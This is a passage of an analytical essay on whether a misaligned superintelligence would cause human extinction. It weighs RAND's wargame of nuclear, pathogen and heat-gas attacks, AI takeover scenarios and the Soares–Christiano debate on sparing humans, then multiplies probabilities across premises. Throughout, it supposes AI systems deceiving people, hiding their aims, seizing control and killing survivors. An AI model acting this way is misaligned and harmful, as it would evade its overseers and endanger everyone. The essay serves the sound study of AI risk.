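Nine countries together own a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. There are too few warheads to hit such a scattered population directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

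In a peer-reviewed literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also says that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He cites one group of scientists who estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine, which would leave up to three billion alive. Another group he cites expects less smoke and a milder outcome.

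But these estimates cover only existing weapons. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a system that ran its own mines and factories could build more. RAND's finding is most reassuring if the AI can use only what people have already built.

Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. They thought a designed attack could probably be far deadlier than any natural plague, so lethality was not the main limit. The harder problem was that communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them in some other way. The report is more cautious than Vermeer's article. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and could not rule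 it out.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population, and that by one estimate, diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. History is only a limited guide, however, because an intelligent attacker would use disease deliberately. Experts disagree widely about the chance that an engineered disease would wipe out humanity. Two of the researchers he cites call it extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

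The third technology, deliberate heating, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer does not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that last for centuries and trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but was unclear about what AI would contribute. A large enough group of people could in principle do the same.

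Unlike the other two, heat reaches everywhere, including islands and countries that close their borders. But it is slow and easy to see. The AI would have to run a huge manufacturing programme while hiding its purpose, the work itself and the rising temperatures, even though many people around the world measure the atmosphere. If people noticed in time and still controlled the factories, they could shut them down. Some might also survive for a while in cooled shelters, while they had power and food.

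### The last survivors

Killing most people and killing everyone are very different tasks, as some simple arithmetic shows.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. If so, an attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave a couple of hundred times that many alive. Even an attack that spared only one person in a million might not cause extinction.

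The table also makes the last steps look easier than they would be, because survivors are not a random sample. Suppose that an attack reaches a fraction $r$ of the population and kills a fraction $k$ of the people it reaches. Out of $N$ people, the number who survive is

$$N(1 - rk)$$

If the attack misses one person in 100,000, then 80,000 people survive even when $k$ is 1. Making the weapon deadlier doesn't reduce that number, because the attack doesn't reach these people. They may live far from anyone else or have shut themselves in early.

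For the same reason, a second attack would probably kill a smaller share of people than the first. Killing 99.99% of the 800,000 survivors would leave only 80 people, but many of those survivors would be hard to reach by any method. The RAND report does accept that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that no single method would then need to be as lethal.

A head count can also overstate the survivors' chances. Eighty thousand people in groups of twenty that never meet are much worse off than a single town of five thousand. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe could cause extinction by leaving the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. The RAND researchers add that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out some time after an attack that didn't kill everyone.

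On the other hand, our ancestors survived in small, scattered groups for most of their history. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in a given year. Survivors of an attack would be worse off than our ancestors were, since they might face a ruined climate and lack the skills to live off the land. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once.

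### Four capabilities

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity, and would fail without any one of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people to support it.

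Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes halting AI development, because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and fund research on AI safety.

The fourth requirement arises because, by this arithmetic, the initial attack would leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep hunting them after the power stations had lost their crews.

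The first requirement is more doubtful. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for a nuclear attack or a designed disease. But in the usual argument for extinction, the system does not have to want people dead, because its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

RAND's own finding about heat gives this idea some support, since it suggests that industrial products could make the whole planet too hot for people. An AI with enough factories might cause that much warming as a side effect. It would have some reason to limit the warming, because computers need cooling, but machines can work in places where people would soon die. Industry on that scale would take a long time to build, and people would have to be unable to stop it, so this method is available mainly to an AI that has already taken over.

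### Killing people after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, similarly argued in its June 2025 reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that an AI would need to kill only enough people to make the rest give up. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population by the Observatory's calculation. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

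The calculation leaves out the soldiers who died before the bombing, but the percentage would still be tiny if they were included. A bigger difference from the AI case is that the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive the occupation. People who believed that surrender meant death would have much less reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or not yet have decided what to do.

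One commenter objected that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction, and losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The commenter also asked for at least one concrete strategy. The reply was that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons for an invented reason and then use them on everybody. Past genocides needed little technology, and the AI might have billions of years to do it.

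The argument from time is strong. Suppose that 800,000 people are in hiding and the system finds and kills half of those who remain each year. After about 20 years, perhaps one person will be left. Most weapons that could not kill everyone in a sudden attack could do so if the search never stopped. But the system has to kill survivors faster than births replace them. If it caught 1% of them each year while their numbers would otherwise grow by 2%, the population would still grow. A system that held everyone in custody would not need a weapon, since it could prevent births and wait about a century.

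Turning people against each other is a less convincing way to kill everyone. Perpetrators of genocide expect to survive it, and some killers would be left at the end. Machines would have to kill them, or the AI would have to trick them into killing themselves. Political control also wouldn't guarantee that the AI could find everyone, since even governments with undisputed sovereignty often know little about what happens in their remotest areas.

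The Observatory's reply shows that RAND's results matter most for an AI that uses mass killing to take power. Such an AI has to act quickly and in secret, while people can still fight back. After a takeover, secrecy matters much less and slower methods could still work. Both organisations think the AI would have to survive and act for some time after people had lost control, and the Observatory assumes that it could.

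### Technologies that nobody has invented

The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three technologies RAND examined. A list of possible causes of human extinction written in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of extinction.

A single technology that could kill everyone would be enough to establish that lethal means exist, so RAND's tests of three technologies could not rule them out. Even if all three had clearly failed, a fourth might still work. But the study identifies problems that any weapon would have to solve, such as how to reach isolated people and how to avoid wrecking the machines the AI runs on. Weapons have become much more destructive since 1900, but the experts RAND and ÓhÉigeartaigh rely on still expect survivors.

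In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the specific technologies at the end of their story are speculative. They think it is "an easier call" that a superintelligence would push its technology close to physical limits. That may well be true in the long run. But physics allows many things that nobody will ever find a way to build, and we can't infer from those limits how soon a new system could get near them. A system that had already taken over could wait for its inventions, though it would also need them less.

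The argument need not depend on such inventions. Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that AI workers could defeat humanity with ordinary technology through sheer numbers. If he is right, the Observatory's argument about time would apply. Extinction would depend on lasting control and a thorough search for survivors, which would be hard to achieve but would not require a new weapon.

Those who do rely on unknown technology make a claim that is hard to test. A single example would prove that some technology could kill everyone, but no number of failed examples can disprove it. Conversely, one good scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis, but ruling out scenarios one at a time can never prove it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable in practice, because it makes predictions only about future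 superintelligences and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They compare it to theology. They are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, accuse it of work that will destroy the world.

Their complaint is mostly about whether training gives AI systems alien goals, which we have assumed here, but it also applies to weapons. If people respond to every demonstration that a proposed weapon would not work by saying that a superintelligence would think of a better one, then no discovery could count against the premise.

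A commenter on their essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a fair defence, since we cannot test human extinction and, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, have no similar extinctions to learn from. But a logical argument still needs premises that support its conclusion. A superintelligence would quite likely invent things we cannot foresee, but it does not follow that one of those things would reach every human being, or that the system could build it before people stopped it.

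People can at least investigate particular inventions before they exist. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines the tiny self-copying machines that Yudkowsky has suggested an AI might use to kill everyone. It covers how far the research had got, what made the machines hard to build and how much machine learning might speed up the work. titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, also consulted an experimental physicist, and later clarified in the comments that the investigation concerned one proposed method and was not meant to refute AI risk as a whole. A skeptic would need many investigations like this, and even then could not cover an invention that nobody had thought of.

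Scientists can find dangers as well as dismiss them. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that do not exist yet, because they feared harm on an unprecedented scale. They could say what they feared and why, so other scientists could check their reasoning.

The appeal to unknown technology would also be partly testable if its supporters said what they expected to see first. For example, they might predict that AI systems will soon turn designs for new kinds of machine into working devices within weeks, in fields where people have been stuck for decades. Seeing this happen would make it much easier to believe that a superintelligence could quickly invent a new weapon. If designs instead piled up faster than laboratories could test them, the time needed for building and testing would look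 like a more serious obstacle.

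## Once in power, would it let people live?

A superintelligence that had taken over the world, could keep itself running and had a way to kill everyone might still let people live. The premise of no sparing is that it would kill them or let them die.

Bales points out an even earlier gap in the argument. If AI systems gain vast power, it does not follow that people lose theirs, because "power" has two meanings. "Power-to" is the ability to get things done, and "power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not do. People subject to illegitimate power-over have always lost something, but power-to need not come at anybody's expense. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may get rich, and the patients gain as well. Instrumental convergence is a claim only about power-to, so anyone who concludes from it that people must lose power is switching to the other meaning.

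Bales does find better reasons to think that a system would disempower people. It might want to control them to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. But these reasons apply only to a system of moderate ability. A weaker one could not control people, and a much stronger one would do the work better itself and have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". He thinks it might not exist, or that a system might disempower people while passing through it and then leave them alone. Even inside the zone, a system might do better by trading with people than by using force.

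His other reason, which does not depend on the zone, is that a system gathering land, minerals and energy may take what people need to live, even if they are neither useful nor dangerous to it. How much it would take depends on whether its goals are open-ended. Bales concludes that if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about how capable and ambitious these systems would be, the case that humans would be disempowered is relatively strong, but he considers their assumptions speculative.

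He says little about extinction except that today, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and that this safeguard would be gone. A superintelligence that can run without people is probably past the Goldilocks zone, so the usual argument for extinction has to rest mostly on resources.

### What a completely indifferent system would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it was indifferent to people and could use more resources. He estimated from memory that a square metre of biosphere contains about ten times the energy that the same area collects from the sun in a day, which is roughly right for land. The whole biosphere therefore contains only as much energy as a week or two of sunshine, but an indifferent system would still use it along with sunlight, as long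 as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it spent on collecting it. If the system surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze whether or not the system had any use for our bodies.

Soares also thought the system would want to prevent competition, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real threat. He expected it to be easier to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to stop them, or to build everything to withstand a second superintelligence. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he wrote. One commenter disagreed that watching everyone would be so difficult, arguing that a civilisation of superintelligent machines could assign several AI guards to every person, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the person's food.

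People often object that we haven't killed all the cows. Soares answered that we keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall sharply, as the number of horses did after the car arrived. Some horses remain because people like them. A superintelligence that liked having people around would spare us too, but Soares thought that making it care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

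His argument is hard to fault if the system gives people no weight, because any gain from killing them, however small, would then be enough. But since the argument depends on that assumption, it gives very little reason to expect the same of a system that gives people even slight weight.

### The price of sparing everyone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in a long reply to Soares. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and he thought sparing them would hold it back mainly by delaying it. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people as a side effect, and he guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. He thought this kind of damage was much more likely to kill people than a shell of collectors around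 the sun, and that the energy in the biosphere was negligible by comparison.

We can check whether a delay would really cost so little. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep slipping out of reach. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the limit $R$, so a delay of $t$ years loses a fraction of roughly

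$$\frac{3t}{R} = \frac{3t}{16.5 \times 10^{9}}$$

A year's delay means losing about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion, which is well within Christiano's range.

Even a system that stayed in the solar system could spare people and give up very little. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so the system could let the daylight through and use all the rest. Sparing people would take a large share of a system's resources only if it was stuck on Earth, where farms and pasture cover more than a third of the land. Every system would start out on Earth, but a patient one would compare what it gave up by sparing people with everything it could get later, though an impatient one might not. Redwood Research's notes on takeover make an exception for a system to which a month's delay matters much more than one part in a million, but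 such a system would also have less reason to attempt a long takeover.

A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Christiano pointed out that humanity would happily spend far more than this on things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. He concluded that even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources the AI could gain by killing them. On this view, Soares had left out the main question of whether the AI would have such a preference and which way it would go.

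### Why it might kill people anyway

Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He gave three possible causes of those deaths that he considered more likely than the AI's indifference to people.

He thought the likeliest was a war between powerful AI systems. For a system without rivals, a week's delay costs a few parts in a trillion. But suppose that two systems are fighting each other and that each one's industry doubles every month. If one of them stops for a week to protect people, it has

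$$2^{-7/30} \approx 0.85$$

times as much industry as it would have had, and might lose the war. Both might then destroy the climate even if both would have preferred to keep people alive. If they could make a binding agreement, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*, this reason would disappear.

A fairly weak AI might also have to kill people to win. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or killing them might be the only way to be sure they couldn't fight back. Commenters on the Redwood notes argued about how much killing this would take. Human coups usually kill a small part of the population, but a general who seizes a country usually wants somebody left to rule, whereas an AI that could run itself would not need subjects. But an AI that is steadily gaining power has little reason to commit a massacre that might provoke a stronger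 response. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has practically won by the time it kills everyone.

The third cause is that the AI's goals might conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a huge data centre, be in a hurry to colonise space, or dislike people.

Soares accepted a good deal of this. He said he had not thought much about these questions, and that an AI was moderately likely to have a tiny bit of concern for "something kinda like humans". He expected one system to win too quickly for a drawn-out fight over resources. He also added a note to the top of the post clarifying that he was only explaining why a truly indifferent AI would kill people. He called the claim that it would be indifferent a "key further piece" of the argument, which he had not tried to defend there beyond a few pointers.

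Another commenter thought this mattered more than Soares allowed. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good grounds for it. The commenter said that climate activists, similarly, should not claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone. Most of the futures he could imagine after a takeover still looked like death to him, even if some might involve copies of people in a computer.

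### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

In the same thread, a commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood notes, gave an early estimate. He put the chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would kill everyone if it killed that many at two in three. The chance of extinction after a takeover would then be

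$$0.5 \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 33\%$$

He soon said that the first number should be nearer a third. He later edited the comment, lowering it to about 20% and giving a 40% chance that more than half of all people die. If the two-in-three figure still held, the chance of extinction would be about 13%.

In his later notes for Redwood, he reached the 25% mentioned earlier by adding up three causes:

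| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed so much that it amounts to death | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AI to take over or keep power | 5% |

In the remaining 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die on average. This adds roughly another quarter of humanity, so he expected about half of everyone alive at the time of a takeover to die. (The next step would be to combine a figure like this with the chances of the other premises.)

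These numbers are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt called the notes low-effort. They are still useful because he explained where they came from, so others can see which guesses matter. For industrial expansion, the largest cause, he thought there was an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough. The chance that people had this protection was therefore

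$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$$

He raised this slightly because the AI might care a lot about people, or might not want to expand quickly.

His conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85% estimate. One reader who otherwise accepted the structure of his argument put the figure at no more than 10 to 15%. If it were 12%, people would have this protection only about 10% of the time, and most takeovers would probably end in mass death.

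Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic himself. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and gave maybe 25% for something like extinction, apparently from the same cause. He also split up the reasons an AI might have to spare people. He gave a 35% chance that it would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on them. He gave a 75% chance that others would make it worth the AI's while, provided that the AI was open to such deals and nobody offered it more to do something else. If these were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one would be

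$$1 - (0.65 \times 0.25) \approx 84\%$$

which is almost exactly his earlier figure. But he agreed that they were not independent, since a universe in which few minds care about creatures like us would make both less likely.

### Who would pay an AI to spare people?

The 75% is the stranger of the two guesses, because a takeover would leave nobody on Earth able to offer the AI anything in return for sparing people. Greenblatt was thinking partly of aliens that the AI might meet later. If some of them would give even a little in exchange for living humans, it might be worth the AI's while to keep a few alive.

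Christiano also included acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. In his example, a human civilisation that had kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that treated people well. A real AI that had taken over could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it would be rewarded. Since sparing people would take so few of its resources, even a small chance of a large reward might be enough.

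The obvious objection is that different aliens might want different things. People object in the same way to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, since different gods might reward different things. One commenter on the notes thought that some aliens might want human beings living freely, while others might prefer them frozen, in a zoo, or improved. To keep its options open, an AI might store everyone as data and sell copies to whoever turned up. Greenblatt replied that it would be odd if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. But the buyers might just be curious about us, and we know little about the tastes of beings we have never met. Soares found a related theory of cooperation between distant civilisations to be "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

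Without these incentives, Greenblatt's case for survival would rest on the AI's own concern for people, which he puts at 35%. A reader who thinks acausal trade is nonsense and doubts that the AI will meet friendly aliens should therefore put the chance of extinction well above 25%.

### Does learning from people make slight concern likely?

Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and much of it expresses some concern for other people and for animals. Christiano and Soares had another long exchange, under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, about whether this would leave a misaligned superintelligence with slight concern for us.

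Christiano started from the only example we have, humans, who care a little about weaker creatures even when they have nothing to gain, and even though evolution wasn't aimed at producing that concern. He thought AI systems were at least as likely to end up this way, because they learn to imitate people and training rewards them for being kind, or at least for looking kind. Soares's summary of the argument was that one example might justify a starting estimate of about 50%, and that details about human evolution might lower it to 10% but shouldn't lower it to 0.1% when the amount of concern needed is so small.

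According to Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, mostly lived among allies, and used their own feelings to guess what others were thinking. On this view, other species might have followed a different route, and machine learning certainly would. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because if about ten separate things each made us kinder, some other set might well do the same for another kind of mind.

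Christiano at first found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped our feelings when our ancestors were less intelligent, and if it had continued for longer, it might have removed any kindness that gave no advantage. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training might remove its concern for people. But that would happen only if the concern made the AI do worse in training, and Christiano saw no general reason why it would. It might in some cases, for example if a company trained a system to win military conflicts.

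Other commenters doubted that people are such an encouraging example. One hated factory farming and would have spent a large part of their money to end it, but would not have minded a future without any chickens. This shows that kindness towards a species need not include wanting more of it. It is weaker evidence that a kind person would kill the chickens that already exist, which is closer to our situation. A commenter on Soares's earlier post made this distinction, saying that an AI that had picked up respect for others from human culture might never choose to create humans, but would leave them alone because they already existed.

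A deeper worry is that the AI's concern for people might change as it became more intelligent. A system that starts out with a vague liking for people might decide, on reflection, that some other being suits this liking better. Soares compared this to people deciding to protect nature and then redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. The result might be lovely, but it would not be the nature they started with. Similarly, an AI might replace humans with a tidier version of humanity. A commenter answered that a system with any kindness at all would foresee this and avoid changing itself in ways that its present self would find horrifying. That would work only if the system already cared about actual people and what they want.

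It also matters what "slight" means. A critic of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person does not spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, and just buys peaches. Suppose that sparing people costs a fraction $c$ of the $R$ galaxies an AI could reach, and that the AI values their survival as much as $v$ galaxies. If it simply tries to get the highest total value, it spares people only when

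$$v > cR$$

With a billion galaxies within reach and a cost of one billionth, people would have to be worth a whole galaxy to it, with all its stars. But if the AI is willing to spend a share $w$ of whatever it has on people, it spares them when

$$w > c$$

and a share of just over a billionth is enough, however many galaxies there are.

Greenblatt replied that he meant the second kind of concern. He thought it was natural, because even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. His critic thought this was a human habit and a poor guide to systems that learn by trial and error. The dispute resembles the earlier one about whether such systems would maximise anything. An AI with a mixture of competing habits might well have a weak one that protects people, but an AI that ranked every possible arrangement of matter by a single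 standard almost certainly would not have one, unless the standard happened to include human survival.

Misalignment alone does not determine whether an AI in power would let people live. An AI could easily have too little concern for people to obey them and still have enough to spare them, though a commenter on the notes argued that if developers were skilful enough to give an AI real concern for people, it would not have taken over. Sparing people when that takes only a billionth of the AI's resources requires much less concern than giving up control of the world for their sake. Similarly, a person can be willing to rob a house but unwilling to kill the family asleep upstairs. Nobody has shown that present training produces even this much concern, or that it would last in a mind far more capable than any examined so far.

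An AI's slight concern for people could also be bad for us. One commenter on Soares's post asked why human writing would leave an AI with a trace of kindness but not a trace of cruelty, or of pleasure in having power over others. The commenter suspected they would rather be killed than find out. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. But he said this is a different argument from the one about atoms, and that a 50% chance that AI kills everyone is nearly as alarming as a 95% chance.

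### Alive but powerless

The ways to spare people that use the fewest resources would leave them with almost nothing. An AI might store their brains as data and run them in a computer. Greenblatt guesses this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with less than a billionth for preserving the Earth. He counts this as death if the people did not consent and would not have accepted it on reflection. Others would count it as death regardless, including many religious people, some of whom might consider it worse than dying.

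The estimates also differ in whether they count an outcome in which an AI lets everyone live out a normal life in comfort but prevents any more births. Greenblatt's estimate in the 2023 thread did not count this as killing people, but it would be extinction under the 300-year definition in his later notes and in the sense used here. An AI that cared only about the people already alive might see nothing wrong with it.

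Survivors might do much better than this. Once the AI had spread to other stars, it could give people a star of their own and lose almost nothing. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might allow this out of slight concern for people, or because people still had weapons destructive enough to make the Earth not worth taking. People could then have good lives and run their own affairs, but they would have almost no say in what happened beyond the Earth. Without such weapons, they would also have no way to protect themselves if the AI systems changed their minds.

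## How probable is extinction if all the premises must hold?

Greenblatt's 25% covers only the last part of the argument, from a takeover to everyone's death. For a misaligned superintelligence to lead to extinction, the takeover must also happen, so all seven premises must be true.

If the premises were independent, so that learning that one was true would tell you nothing about the others, you could multiply their probabilities. These values are invented, to show how the multiplication works:

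| Probability of each premise | Probability that all seven hold |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01 |

Somebody could therefore find every premise very likely and still think that extinction probably won't happen.

But the premises are not independent, because several of them depend on how able the system is. A system that can outthink all of humanity would also find it easier to get money, defeat resistance and design robots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all possible worlds contain a system so able that each premise has a probability of 0.95, and that the other half contain a weaker system for which each has 0.65. The average for each premise is still 0.8, but the probability that all seven hold is

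$$\frac{0.95^7 + 0.65^7}{2} \approx 0.37$$

which is nearly twice the 0.21 in the table. This happens because each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that we are in a world with the abler system. Before we know anything, the seventh premise has a probability of 0.8. Once the other six have come true, it has a probability of 0.92.

Multiplying is always correct if each probability takes the earlier premises as given:

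$$P(\text{all seven}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2) \times \dots$$

where the bar means "given that". The mistake is to put in the probability that each premise would have by itself.

Ability doesn't link all seven premises equally, though. A more capable system is not obviously more likely to want power over people or to refuse to spare them, and Bales's point about the Goldilocks zone suggests that a very strong system might have less reason to bother with us. If these two premises each have a probability of 0.8 in every world, and ability affects only the other five as just described, the probability that all seven hold is about 0.28.

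If each of the seven premises has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are connected. It is 0.8 if all seven are true in exactly the same worlds, and 0 if at least one fails in every world. It can never be higher than the probability of the least likely premise, so anyone who gives one premise a probability of 0.1 can give the whole argument at most 0.1.

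### Does splitting an argument make it look weaker?

People who doubt that AI will kill everyone often point out how many things would have to go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning can make almost anything look improbable, and he named it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the risk in stages but lists three ways the method can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall estimate. And the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

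Reluctance to give high probabilities can greatly lower the combined probability. If someone never gives a premise more than 0.9, and doesn't assume the earlier premises are true when judging each one, the probability that all the premises hold can be at most about 0.35 for ten premises and 0.12 for twenty. The same argument could have ten premises or twenty, depending on how finely its author divides it.

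In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which is roughly what you get by multiplying together six stages with a 50% chance each. Trump's win can't show that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly connected, since whatever got him through the early ones was likely to help him later.

A single overall guess isn't necessarily better. Carlsmith replies that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion's probability directly, can hide how much the conclusion requires, and that some events do depend on many things happening. Someone who says only that superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone is still committed to a high probability for every premise the conclusion needs.

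Leaving out other routes is easier to correct, because we can estimate their probabilities separately and combine them with the main estimate. For example, machines could cause extinction without seizing power, by lawfully buying up what people need. If the main route had a 20% chance and this one had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 = 24\%$. Carlsmith thought he should add perhaps a percentage point or two to his own estimate for cases of power-seeking that did not fit his premises.

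### Two estimates built from premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

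| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making these systems safe from unintended power-seeking will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
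| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the individual probabilities are enough to produce that change. If we raise each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%, the product is just over 10%.

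Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the second result is not independent support for the first.

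Much of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether people would build such systems and how hard it would be to make them safe, and we have assumed those doubts away. His figures give a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment if we grant his first three claims, and 40% if we also grant the trillion dollars of damage. If a quarter of these cases ended with everyone dead, which is Greenblatt's figure for takeovers, the chance of extinction would be between 6.5% and 10%. This range only roughly combines two people's guesses about slightly different things. It may well be too low for a superintelligence, which would be harder to stop than the weakest systems Carlsmith had in mind.

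A sketch on the Effective Altruism Forum is about extinction itself. It assumes that people develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and has three premises:

1. People will build goal-directed, superhuman AI systems (98%).
2. These systems will have values that would result in human extinction if they were realised (7%).
3. The systems will be able to realise their values (83%).

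Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 6%. The writer warned readers not to take the probabilities seriously, and was uneasy about the last premise's probability. It seemed mad to be confident that a system with more cognitive power than all of humanity couldn't kill us, but the writer found existing accounts of how it would do so unsatisfying.

The 7% figure accounts for nearly all the doubt. The writer thought that language models absorb a lot of human thinking, including value judgements, and saw no good reason to expect their successors to pursue a nearly random goal. A commenter replied that a system doesn't need an extreme goal to be deadly, since humans have wiped out many species without single-mindedly maximising anything.

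The 7% covers all goal-directed superhuman systems, including any aligned ones. A well-aligned system would not have goals that kill everyone, so the figure must be higher for misaligned systems. If the writer had thought that 20% of these systems would be misaligned (an invented figure), then 35% of the misaligned ones would have deadly values, and the chance of extinction from a misaligned system would be $0.35 \times 0.83 \approx 29\%$.

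Carlsmith's 5% and the sketch's 6% are therefore much less similar than they look. Carlsmith's figure is the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, allowing for the chance that nobody builds the systems by then, while the sketch's is the probability of extinction at any time, given that people have built transformative AI.

### What the surveys ask

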